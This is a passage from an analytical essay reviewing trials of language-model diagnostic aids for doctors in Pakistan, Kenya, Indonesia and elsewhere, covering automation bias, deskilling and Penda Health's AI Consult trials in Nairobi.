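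Weaker doctors also have more room to improve, but that alone can't explain the Pakistani result. In the United States, GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than the comparison group after adjustment, and access to it raised doctors' scores by 2 points, about an eighth of the gap. The gap in Pakistan was about 40 points, so closing an eighth of it would have raised scores by 5 points. The Pakistani doctors gained more than 27 points, about 70% of the gap. Even the top of the confidence interval for the American doctors' gain, 8 points out of 16, would imply a gain of only 20 points in Pakistan. This calculation is rough because the American gap is uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 30 points.

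The Pakistani doctors evidently gained much more from the model than the Americans did. They may have trusted it more because they knew less. But training, a better model or enthusiasm for AI could also explain the difference, and doctors who complete 20 hours of AI training are probably keener than average. The comparison group had also done the training but had to work without the tool, which may have discouraged them.

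Better models also seem to help strong doctors. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports a randomized trial with 101 fully qualified doctors across the United States. Doctors did better with access to GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, even though some who had access didn't use it. The trial tested general doctors on questions that might otherwise go to a specialist, so many may have been working outside their expertise. It still suggests that the American result from 2023 reflects the model and how doctors used it as much as how good American doctors are.

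Another reason to expect weaker doctors to gain more is that they have more wrong answers to correct. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries answered questions before and after seeing the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of 215 wrong answers (51%) and changed 23 of 521 right answers to wrong ones (4.4%).

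If all doctors switched at those rates, a doctor who starts at 50% accuracy would correct 51% of the wrong answers and spoil 4.4% of the right ones, for a net gain of about 23 points. A doctor who starts at 90% would gain about one point, and one above about 92% would get slightly worse. The weaker doctor gains more only because there are more errors to correct. The calculation assumes that weak doctors reject bad advice as well as strong ones do, which is doubtful. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tests how trained doctors respond to errors that researchers have planted.

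A trial in Kenya, Indonesia and the Netherlands is a better test than comparing Pakistan with the United States, because it used the same design in all three countries. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* gives the overall results for its 249 doctors, half of whom had access to GPT-4o. *How Large Language Models Can Affect Clinical Reasoning* breaks them down by stage of the consultation. The gains below are in percentage points:

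| | Kenya | Indonesia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 18.0 | 10.7 | 7.2 |
| Diagnosis | 15.1 | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Gathering information | 17.1 | 10.7 | 11.9 |
| Management, such as treatment and advice | 27.3 | 15.7 | 12.3 |

Kenyan doctors gained the most at every stage, and access to the model narrowed the performance gap between Kenya and the Netherlands. The confidence intervals for the two countries' overall gains don't overlap, so the difference in gains is unlikely to be due to chance. The Dutch gain in diagnosis was too small to distinguish from zero. I think this is the best evidence that doctors in poorer countries benefit more from language models.

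The comparison between countries is weaker evidence that less knowledgeable doctors benefit more, because countries differ in more than their doctors' knowledge. If the weakest doctors gained most, their scores should move closer to those of their colleagues in the same country. This happened in Kenya, but in Indonesia access to the model widened the spread of scores. Doctors who used GPT-4o more also gained more, but they chose how much to use it, so the keenest or most able may have used it most.

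The size of the gains in Kenya also depends on the comparison group, which had no online resources, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Big Unknown*. The American and Pakistani comparison groups could use Google. An ordinary search engine might therefore have produced some of the gain in Kenya, and the trial can't show how much.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* compares doctors at four levels of experience within one institution, from those who had just finished their general training to senior blood specialists, with seven doctors at each level. Each doctor diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease, first alone and then with a model's suggestions. The specialists did significantly better at first, but the differences between levels were no longer significant once the doctors had seen the suggestions. With only seven doctors per level,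 a sizeable difference could remain without reaching significance. The study also had no group that tried the cases again without the model. The results are consistent with the idea that weaker doctors catch up, but the study is too small to be strong evidence for it.

A proper test would first measure each doctor's skill, then randomly assign doctors at each skill level to work with no help, a search engine or a language model. It should use different cases for the two steps. Some doctors do badly on a first test through bad luck, and they will tend to improve on the next one with or without help. Training would be randomly assigned separately. All the doctors would have the same cases and graders, and those given a language model would all use the same one.

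Such a trial would have to be large. If half the doctors are weak and half are strong, detecting a difference in gains between the two groups takes about four times as many doctors as detecting an average gain of the same size. Goh and colleagues found a gain of 3 points for trainees and 0.5 for senior doctors, but their trial had only 50 doctors, too few to tell whether the difference was real.

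*The Big Unknown* (2024), the AEA RCT Registry entry for the three-country trial, includes a plan to look at doctors' experience. This would help, but experience is a poor substitute for measuring skill directly, because the African surveys found that age and job title explained little of the variation in what clinicians knew.

### What written cases leave out

In Goh and colleagues' trial, the written case included the patient's history, examination findings and laboratory results, which the weakest clinicians often fail to collect. The scoring also rewarded doctors for identifying the findings that mattered, which is easier when somebody else has collected them.

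When Yang and colleagues cut the case records down to the admission notes and basic tests, such as a blood count, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coverage fell from 76.1% to 45.1%. That is about what the gastroenterologists achieved with outside help and the full record. The shortened notes still came from large Chinese hospitals and are probably more thorough than those from a busy rural clinic.

The three-country trial came closer to a real consultation. Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial records, lists nine stages. Doctors first list possible diagnoses from the presenting problem, then say what they would ask, what they would examine and which tests they would order. GPT-4o improved this part of the work in all three countries. As in the vignette surveys, though, the doctors only had to name examinations, not perform them.

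Doctors in the Pakistani trial spent about ten minutes on each case, in a session set aside for this, and the researchers had already written out the patient's details. Real clinic visits can be far shorter, such as the 1.6-minute visits in Bihar.

Many of the cases are also unlike those that doctors in a village clinic see every day. Tang and Yang and colleagues chose difficult cases on purpose, and Goh and colleagues avoided simple ones. The three-country trial is a better guide because it used common conditions, such as infections and breathing problems. But in Indonesia and Kenya, the gain in management was 12 to 14 points smaller on the more demanding cases. This doesn't fit the idea that a language model is most useful when a case is beyond the doctor's knowledge.

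The participants in the American, Pakistani and three-country trials were all doctors, and many had links to universities. The Kenyan site was Aga Khan University Hospital in Nairobi, which is very different from a dispensary where a nurse or clinical officer works alone.

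## Experiments on wrong advice, and evidence of skill loss

Even good models are sometimes wrong, and an average gain doesn't show how doctors respond to the errors. A doctor who spots an error loses only a little time, but one who follows it may abandon a correct diagnosis and leave the patient worse off than if the clinic had no tool.

### Why limited knowledge may make wrong advice more dangerous

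Aviation researchers knew about automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's advice, before anyone studied it in medicine. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study of machine-read heart traces. Clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

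A missing alert can also mislead clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a small study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

Clinicians check advice against what they already know. If a tool suggests malaria for a feverish child who is breathing fast, a nurse who doesn't know that fast breathing points to pneumonia lacks that reason to doubt the tool.

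Some evidence from image reading suggests that wrong advice misleads less expert clinicians more. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Real systems make far fewer errors than this one, so the effect may not be as large in practice.

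Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. When the tool was wrong, its fluent explanations lowered lay people's accuracy by about 21%, while primary care physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Orson Xu, who led the study, suggests that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while beginners may treat it as part of the evidence.

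Clinicians in under-resourced areas fall somewhere between Xu's students and his physicians. Many have years of practice, but age predicted competence poorly in the African surveys, so experience may protect them less than it protected Xu's physicians.

*Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice impaired doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or a human expert. A clinical officer who phones a senior colleague runs a similar risk, though an AI tool can give advice on every patient.

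### The planted-error trial in Pakistan

The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is the most relevant to doctors in poorer countries. It involved 44 registered doctors with an MBBS, who took part in person or by video. Their 20 hours of AI training covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to judge their answers.

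Each doctor had 75 minutes to work through six vignettes. For every case, they could consult their usual resources and an optional recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors had access to the unmodified recommendations, and the other half had access to versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

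Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The scoring rules, registered in *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), are essentially the same as those of the earlier American and Pakistani trials.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
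| Score for the final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These differences are averages over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors didn't affect how doctors handled the other three, the reasoning score on the flawed cases must have fallen by about 28 points.

Automation bias may not have caused the whole drop. Even if every doctor had recognised and ignored the wrong recommendations, they would have worked on those three cases without good advice, while the control group had it. The same team's earlier trial found that access to GPT-4o improved performance by about 28 points, roughly the loss on the flawed cases here. The drop is therefore consistent with doctors ignoring the bad advice as well as with doctors believing it. A third group with no advice would have separated these explanations and shown whether a tool that is wrong half the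 time is worse than no tool.

As in the earlier trial, both groups had the training, so the result can't show whether training protects doctors against bad advice.

The trial was easier than a clinic in one respect, since the doctors had about 12 minutes per case. The registry entry, Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, lists fatigue during long shifts and reduced vigilance on hard cases among the reasons people accept advice uncritically. But a current model would make far fewer errors than three in six on cases like these.

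### Warning signals

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained doctors six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations for everyone. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to set their expectations, and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

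The doctors with this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain for something that needs no extra training, although the interval is wide. Because these doctors received both pieces of information, it is unclear from the trial which one helped.

The test probably favoured the traffic light. The researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so the other three models had no particular reason to repeat them. In a real clinic, if all the models were trained mostly on texts about rich countries, they could all underrate the same tropical disease, and the light would be green when the advice was wrong. The signal also requires answers from three other models for each case, which a clinic with a poor internet connection may be unable to get.

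### When a tool helps and when it harms

Whether a clinician gains overall depends on how often good advice corrects an error and how often bad advice creates one. Suppose a doctor settles on a diagnosis and then sees the tool's answer. Four quantities matter:

- d is the share of cases the doctor gets right alone.
- t is the share the tool gets right.
- s is the chance that a doctor who is wrong switches to correct advice.
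- w is the chance that a doctor who is right switches to wrong advice.

The doctor gains on cases where the doctor is wrong, the tool is right and the doctor switches. If the tool's errors are independent of the doctor's, these make up (1 − d) × t × s of all cases. The doctor loses on cases where the doctor is right, the tool is wrong and the doctor switches, which make up d × (1 − t) × w. The change in accuracy is therefore:

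change = (1 − d)ts − d(1 − t)w

If s is 0.6 and w is 0.5, a doctor who is right in 40% of cases and uses a tool that is right in 80% gains on 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 28.8% of cases and loses on 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 4%. The net gain is 24.8 percentage points. These numbers are invented, as are those in the table, which repeats the calculation for a stronger doctor and a weaker tool.

| | Doctor right in 40% of cases | Doctor right in 80% of cases |
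|---|---|---|
| Tool right in 80% of cases | +24.8 points | +1.6 points |
| Tool right in 50% of cases | +8.0 points | −14.0 points |

With these values of s and w, the better tool helps any doctor who is right less than about 83% of the time, and the worse tool helps only those below about 55%. A mediocre tool could therefore be useful in a clinic whose doctors diagnose very poorly but harmful in the district hospital that supervises the clinic.

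The table assumes that weak and strong doctors are equally likely to follow wrong advice, but the mammography experiment suggests they are not. This difference matters much more when the tool is poor. If w is 0.9 for the weaker doctor, the gain from the better tool shrinks only from 24.8 to 21.6 points, because wrong advice is rare and this doctor has few right answers to lose. The 8-point gain from the worse tool disappears.

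Weak clinicians may also be more willing to accept correct advice, which would raise s. A clinician who always follows the tool has s = w = 1, and the formula reduces to t − d. The weaker doctor would then gain 40 points with the better tool, compared with 24.8 from accepting advice selectively. A clinician who is usually wrong does better to trust a tool that is usually right, even though blind trust is generally a bad habit. Ignoring good advice can do more harm than accepting bad advice, and some Kenyan clinicians in a trial with real patients ignored justified alerts.

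The formula also needs adjusting if the doctor and the tool are wrong on the same cases, as they probably often are, because a confusing case is likely to confuse both. Each tool error that falls on a case the doctor had wrong, instead of one the doctor had right, lowers the gain by s − w, or 0.1 in this example, because it removes a chance to correct a mistake but can no longer mislead the doctor. For the weaker doctor and the better tool, 8% of cases are ones that only the doctor gets right. If all those tool errors fell on the doctor's own errors instead, the gain would drop only from 24.8 to 24.0 points. However, the overlap means that nobody catches the hardest cases, and a doctor whose wrong diagnosis matches the tool's may become more confident in it.

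### Measured rates of switching

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* provides measured values for the formula. The dermatology doctors answered alone before seeing the answer from CORA, an AI system, so the study directly recorded when a doctor gave up a correct answer. Doctors who were wrong at first switched to correct advice 64.3% of the time, while those who were right at first switched to wrong advice 35.4% of the time (17 of 48 cases).

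CORA was wrong more often on questions that doctors had also missed (44 of 215, or 20%) than on those they had answered correctly (48 of 521, or 9%). With the measured rates, the formula predicts a gain of 13.3 points, but the actual gain was 11.8. The overlap in errors explains about half of the difference. The rest comes from six correct answers that doctors abandoned even though CORA had given the same answer.

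CORA displayed the sources for each answer, and doctors judged whether the sources supported it. This judgement made a large difference to what they did next:

| | Doctor thought a source supported the answer | Doctor thought no source supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor switched | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

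Medical AI products often include citations as a safeguard, on the assumption that doctors will check them. Here, doctors who believed they had found support for a wrong answer usually gave up their own right one. The wrong-advice figures come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't vary the citations at random, so some of the pattern may reflect how plausible the answers were. But the participants were answering questions in their own specialty, and most had at least four years' experience after their training. A nurse in a rural health centre would probably find it harder to tell a source that proves an answer from one that merely mentions the right disease.

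Very accurate tools leave less room for this kind of harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial of an AI system in which the displayed answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists lost accuracy by adopting a wrong answer in 12 readings, or 0.2% of the total. But the pathologists were specialists reading images, a narrower task than working out why a patient has a fever, and no language model has been nearly that accurate in the tests built around African clinics.

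### Skill loss among experienced doctors

The formula treats the doctor's own accuracy, d, as fixed. If relying on a tool lowers d, the doctor does worse when the tool is unavailable and is less able to catch its mistakes when it is available.

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps in late 2021. After that, the same doctors worked with or without the system depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after it, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change.

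Their measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). It fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, lower than the same doctors' rate before they had the tool, but that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

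Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI. But they didn't randomize doctors to exposure, and a lot changed at the same time:

- The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients off their waiting lists. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who points out that busier or more tired doctors might find fewer growths.
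- The patients were different. More were men, which should have raised the rate, but they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The researchers adjusted for sex and age, though Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some confounding probably remains.
- Nobody recorded how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.
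- The centres with the highest rates at the start fell the most, which could be partly chance. An unusually good three months tends to precede a more ordinary three.

Osmani also doubts that a doctor with 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may only have changed their habits. A doctor can reverse a bad habit much faster than relearn a skill.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used a similar system. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but after adjustment their rates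 before the AI and after its removal were nearly the same.

The two studies may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary and end when doctors stop using the tool. The Norwegian result is imprecise, though. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, and the confidence interval for the whole group is consistent with a moderate loss or a moderate gain.

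Both studies took place in Europe and concern spotting something on a screen. A language model helps with a different task, choosing which questions to ask and which diseases to consider. *Augmentation or erosion?*, based on a search of four databases up to August 2026, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study and classed it as an early signal. It is unclear how far that evidence applies to a clinical officer in Kenya, who may have less skill to lose than a Polish specialist but is more likely to lose the tool to a power cut or a failed connection.

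### Whether tools teach

A tool could also improve a clinician's own skill, as a good senior colleague does. The Norwegian trial tested this fairly directly for image reading. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was marking them, and Pedersen and colleagues had expected this improvement to persist after they removed the AI. The adjusted results show no lasting gain.

Other studies are more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared Polish doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI detection to others who had learned conventionally. The AI-trained doctors did better on quality measures when they later worked independently. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so the AI-trained group may have been better doctors to begin with. Pedersen and colleagues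 also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after the tool was introduced, and the strongest doctors improved faster. Three years of ordinary practice could have produced the same improvement, so the study can't show that the tool improved their skills.

This evidence doesn't show whether a clinician who sees hundreds of correct diagnoses from a language model will learn to make them unaided. That seems plausible for common conditions if the clinician reads the reasons and later learns what happened to the patient. In a clinic where patients rarely return, the clinician may never find out which advice was right.

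### Trainees who never acquire the skill

Experienced doctors could lose diagnostic skills by relying on AI, and students who always have it may never develop them. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* raises the concern that trainees who use models just to get answers will get less practice at listing possible diagnoses, picking out the dangerous ones and changing their minds when new information arrives. The warnings it cites come mostly from opinion pieces and surveys. Experiments such as Xu's show that students defer to wrong advice, but those students may still become good doctors.

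Measuring the effect on trainees is harder than measuring skill loss because trainees have no earlier performance to compare with. Researchers would have to compare students who trained with a tool to students who trained without one, testing both groups without it. The comparison should run for years, since students with a tool may look better at first. Educators are still at an earlier stage, and *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on the limits of AI and then worked with a chatbot.

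Clinicians may be somewhat protected from wrong advice if they form their own view before seeing it. In Xu's study, both lay people and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first, according to Columbia DBMI. Software could therefore ask for the clinician's diagnosis before displaying its own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* instead tested suggestions that arrived while doctors were still gathering information, and reported a sign of overreliance. But if software waits for the clinician's diagnosis, its advice comes after the clinician has chosen which questions to ask, and a weak clinician's main problem may be the questions they fail to ask.

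A possible compromise is to give students the tool only after they commit to a diagnosis, but let working clinicians see its suggested questions earlier. Students would still need to learn to examine patients because the tool depends on what they find.

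## Trials with real patients in Kenya and Nigeria

Researchers have also tested language models with real patients in clinics in Kenya and Nigeria. The results depend heavily on who judges the care and what information they can see.

### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers see more than 1,000 patients a day. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes as they type them into the electronic medical record. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built it.

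In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. They did so in about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct. Penda then rebuilt the tool to run by itself. Since January 2025 it has worked like this:

1. The clinician fills in a part of the record, such as the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines.
2. When the clinician moves on to another part, the record system sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o, without the patient's name. The accompanying instructions describe Penda's clinics, summarise the relevant guidelines and give examples of minor and serious problems.
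3. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow, for moderate concerns, appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red, for serious ones, is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.
5. The clinician changes the entry or leaves it alone. After a change, the system checks the record again.

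The timing took several attempts to get right. An early design checked the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. Penda added the green tick because clinicians were waiting for alerts that weren't coming. It also chose GPT-4o over slower models that reason for longer, because advice that comes too late is useless.

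The threshold for a red alert mattered as much. At first the tool required far more detail about the patient's history than Penda's clinicians normally record, so the team relaxed the rule to keep clinicians from ignoring the alerts. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, still trigger a red alert. Unlike Tropicaid in the 1980s, AI Consult doesn't lead the clinician through a list of questions, but it prompts them for some of the information it needs.

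Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which the tool helped. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The alert depended on a recorded heart rate, and it would have been little use if Njeri couldn't recognize a murmur.

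### The comparison of nearly 40,000 visits

Penda and OpenAI ran the first large study of the tool. OpenAI paid for it, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who judged the results. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The final comparison covered 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it.

A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results cover visits from 1 March onwards. The error rates below are approximate because they are calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

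| | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

A 16% reduction in diagnostic errors means that about one visit in 18 avoided such an error, which is a worthwhile gain for a few seconds of computing. But reviewers still found treatment errors in about half of the visits where clinicians had the tool, and it often failed to flag them. When AI Consult's final rating of the treatment was green, reviewers found an error in 34% of cases.

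These gains depended partly on coaching and feedback. During the first month, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. The tool ran invisibly for the clinicians without access, so Penda could count the alerts they would have seen. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told each clinician how they ranked at resolving alerts. The unresolved share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. In the month before this campaign, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were only 6% and 4%, small enough to be due to chance. A health ministry that installed similar software without the coaching would probably see reductions closer to these.

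By the end, the typical note was also longer with the tool, at about 600 characters compared with 490 without it. Reviewers will find fewer omissions in a fuller note even if the care was the same, which may help explain why the largest reduction was in history-taking errors. But visits took longer with the tool, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0, so clinicians may also have done more for the patient.

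The reviewers weren't very consistent either. Two reviewers rating the same visit agreed on whether the diagnosis was wrong only somewhat more often than chance (a kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Inconsistent ratings usually hide a difference rather than create one, so this casts more doubt on the exact size of the reductions than on their direction.

Clinicians may also have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but stayed at 45–50% among those who couldn't. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes, but they may equally have learned to write notes that the software wouldn't flag. Telling the two apart would require taking the tool away and watching the clinicians with patients.

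Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, but only about 39% answered. In the group with the tool, 3.8% didn't feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Whether patients went to a different clinic or pharmacy was a poor measure of quality. Patients whom reviewers thought had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to go elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because many had come for medicine and left satisfied.

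Penda's staff also reported two deaths, one in each group. AI Consult had generated several red alerts in both cases. One patient was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician had no access to the tool and never saw the alerts. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The alerts recommended giving oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw them, since pop-ups weren't appearing reliably in the first weeks.

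### The randomized trial

The trial Agweyu and colleagues reported in 2026 is a stronger test because researchers followed up nearly all the patients and an independent panel judged their outcomes. The Gates Foundation funded it and PATH sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

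The trial took place in all 16 clinics between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The researchers randomized 103 clinical officers rather than individual patients, because an officer would remember what they had learned from the tool when seeing the next patient. Of these officers, 52 had AI Consult and 51 used the same record system with the tool switched off. They saw 9,691 patients, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them. The trial excluded patients who needed emergency care on arrival and those who came for routine visits such as vaccinations.

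Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group each patient was in. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to a hospital or emergency department, and harm such as a missed diagnosis, a dangerous prescription or death. Two doctors from a panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided whether each reported event met this definition.

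| | AI Consult | No AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admissions or deaths | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, this means roughly 23% fewer of them, with an interval from 45% fewer to 8% more, so the trial didn't establish a benefit. In absolute terms, the estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

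The trial may have understated the tool's benefit. Penda's earlier rollout ended on 18 April, four days before the trial began in the same network, so many officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult for the previous 11 weeks. If they had learned from it, the comparison group already had some of that benefit when the trial began. Penda also audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, which left less room for improvement than in a typical public clinic.

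### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

Before adjustment, failures were slightly more common with AI Consult (2.2% against 2.0%, an odds ratio of about 1.08). Adjustment changed this to an apparent benefit, probably because the two groups' patients attended different clinics.

The researchers randomized officers, and each patient was counted in the group of the officer they saw. The Zimmerman clinic saw 1,088 patients from the AI Consult group and 401 from the other group, while the Pipeline clinic saw 90 and 585. If the AI Consult group had more patients from clinics where people are sicker, it could have more failures even if the tool helped everyone.

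Suppose there are only two clinics, and the tool prevents a fifth of failures in each. These numbers are invented.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A (healthier patients) | 30 failures in 3,000 patients (1.0%) | 8 failures in 1,000 patients (0.8%) |
| Clinic B (sicker patients) | 30 failures in 1,000 patients (3.0%) | 72 failures in 3,000 patients (2.4%) |
| Both clinics | 60 failures in 4,000 patients (1.5%) | 80 failures in 4,000 patients (2.0%) |

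The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall because three-quarters of its patients went to the clinic where failures are common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's model avoided the problem by comparing patients within each clinic, and it also allowed for some officers having more failures than others, whatever their group. Confirming that this happened in the trial would require the number of failures at each clinic, but patients were spread unevenly enough to make it plausible.

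The adjusted figure is therefore the better one, and Agweyu and colleagues treat it as their main result. Still, the shift from 1.08 to 0.77 is large, so the result depends more on the statistical adjustment than it would in a trial with balanced groups. Randomizing officers separately within each clinic, as Penda did in the earlier rollout, would have reduced the problem.

The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favour AI Consult, but they aren't independent results, so they add little support to the overall finding. The whole trial had only 196 failures, about 12 per clinic, so the statistical model pulled each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Because that average favoured the tool, most of the clinic estimates were bound to favour it too.

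### Why it would take more than 100,000 patients

The researchers had planned for a much larger effect, enrolling enough patients to detect a fall in treatment failure from an expected 2% without the tool to 1% with it. Few medical interventions halve a failure rate, and this one could help patients only through clinicians, who might ignore it.

A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions with a bad outcome without and with the tool:

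n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The result depends mostly on the bottom of the fraction, because halving the difference between the groups roughly quadruples the number of patients.

| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Patients needed in both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
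| Treatment failure, halved | 2.0% | 1.0% | 4,600 |
| Treatment failure, cut by a quarter | 2.0% | 1.5% | 21,600 |
| Hospital admission or death, cut by a quarter | 0.36% | 0.27% | 122,000 |

These totals are too low for a trial like the Kenyan one. Patients who see the same officer tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information, and some patients can't be reached afterwards. Adjusting for both problems as Agweyu and colleagues did raises every total by about two-thirds.

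Their figure of more than 100,000 patients is for a trial measuring rare events such as hospital admission and death. It comes from simulations by two outside academics, one of them Jishnu Das, a co-author of the Delhi and African surveys. Bilal Mateen of PATH, a senior author of the trial, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people. The team decided not to extend the study because of the cost and effort. A trial limited to patients at higher risk, such as sick infants, could be much smaller because more of them would have bad outcomes.

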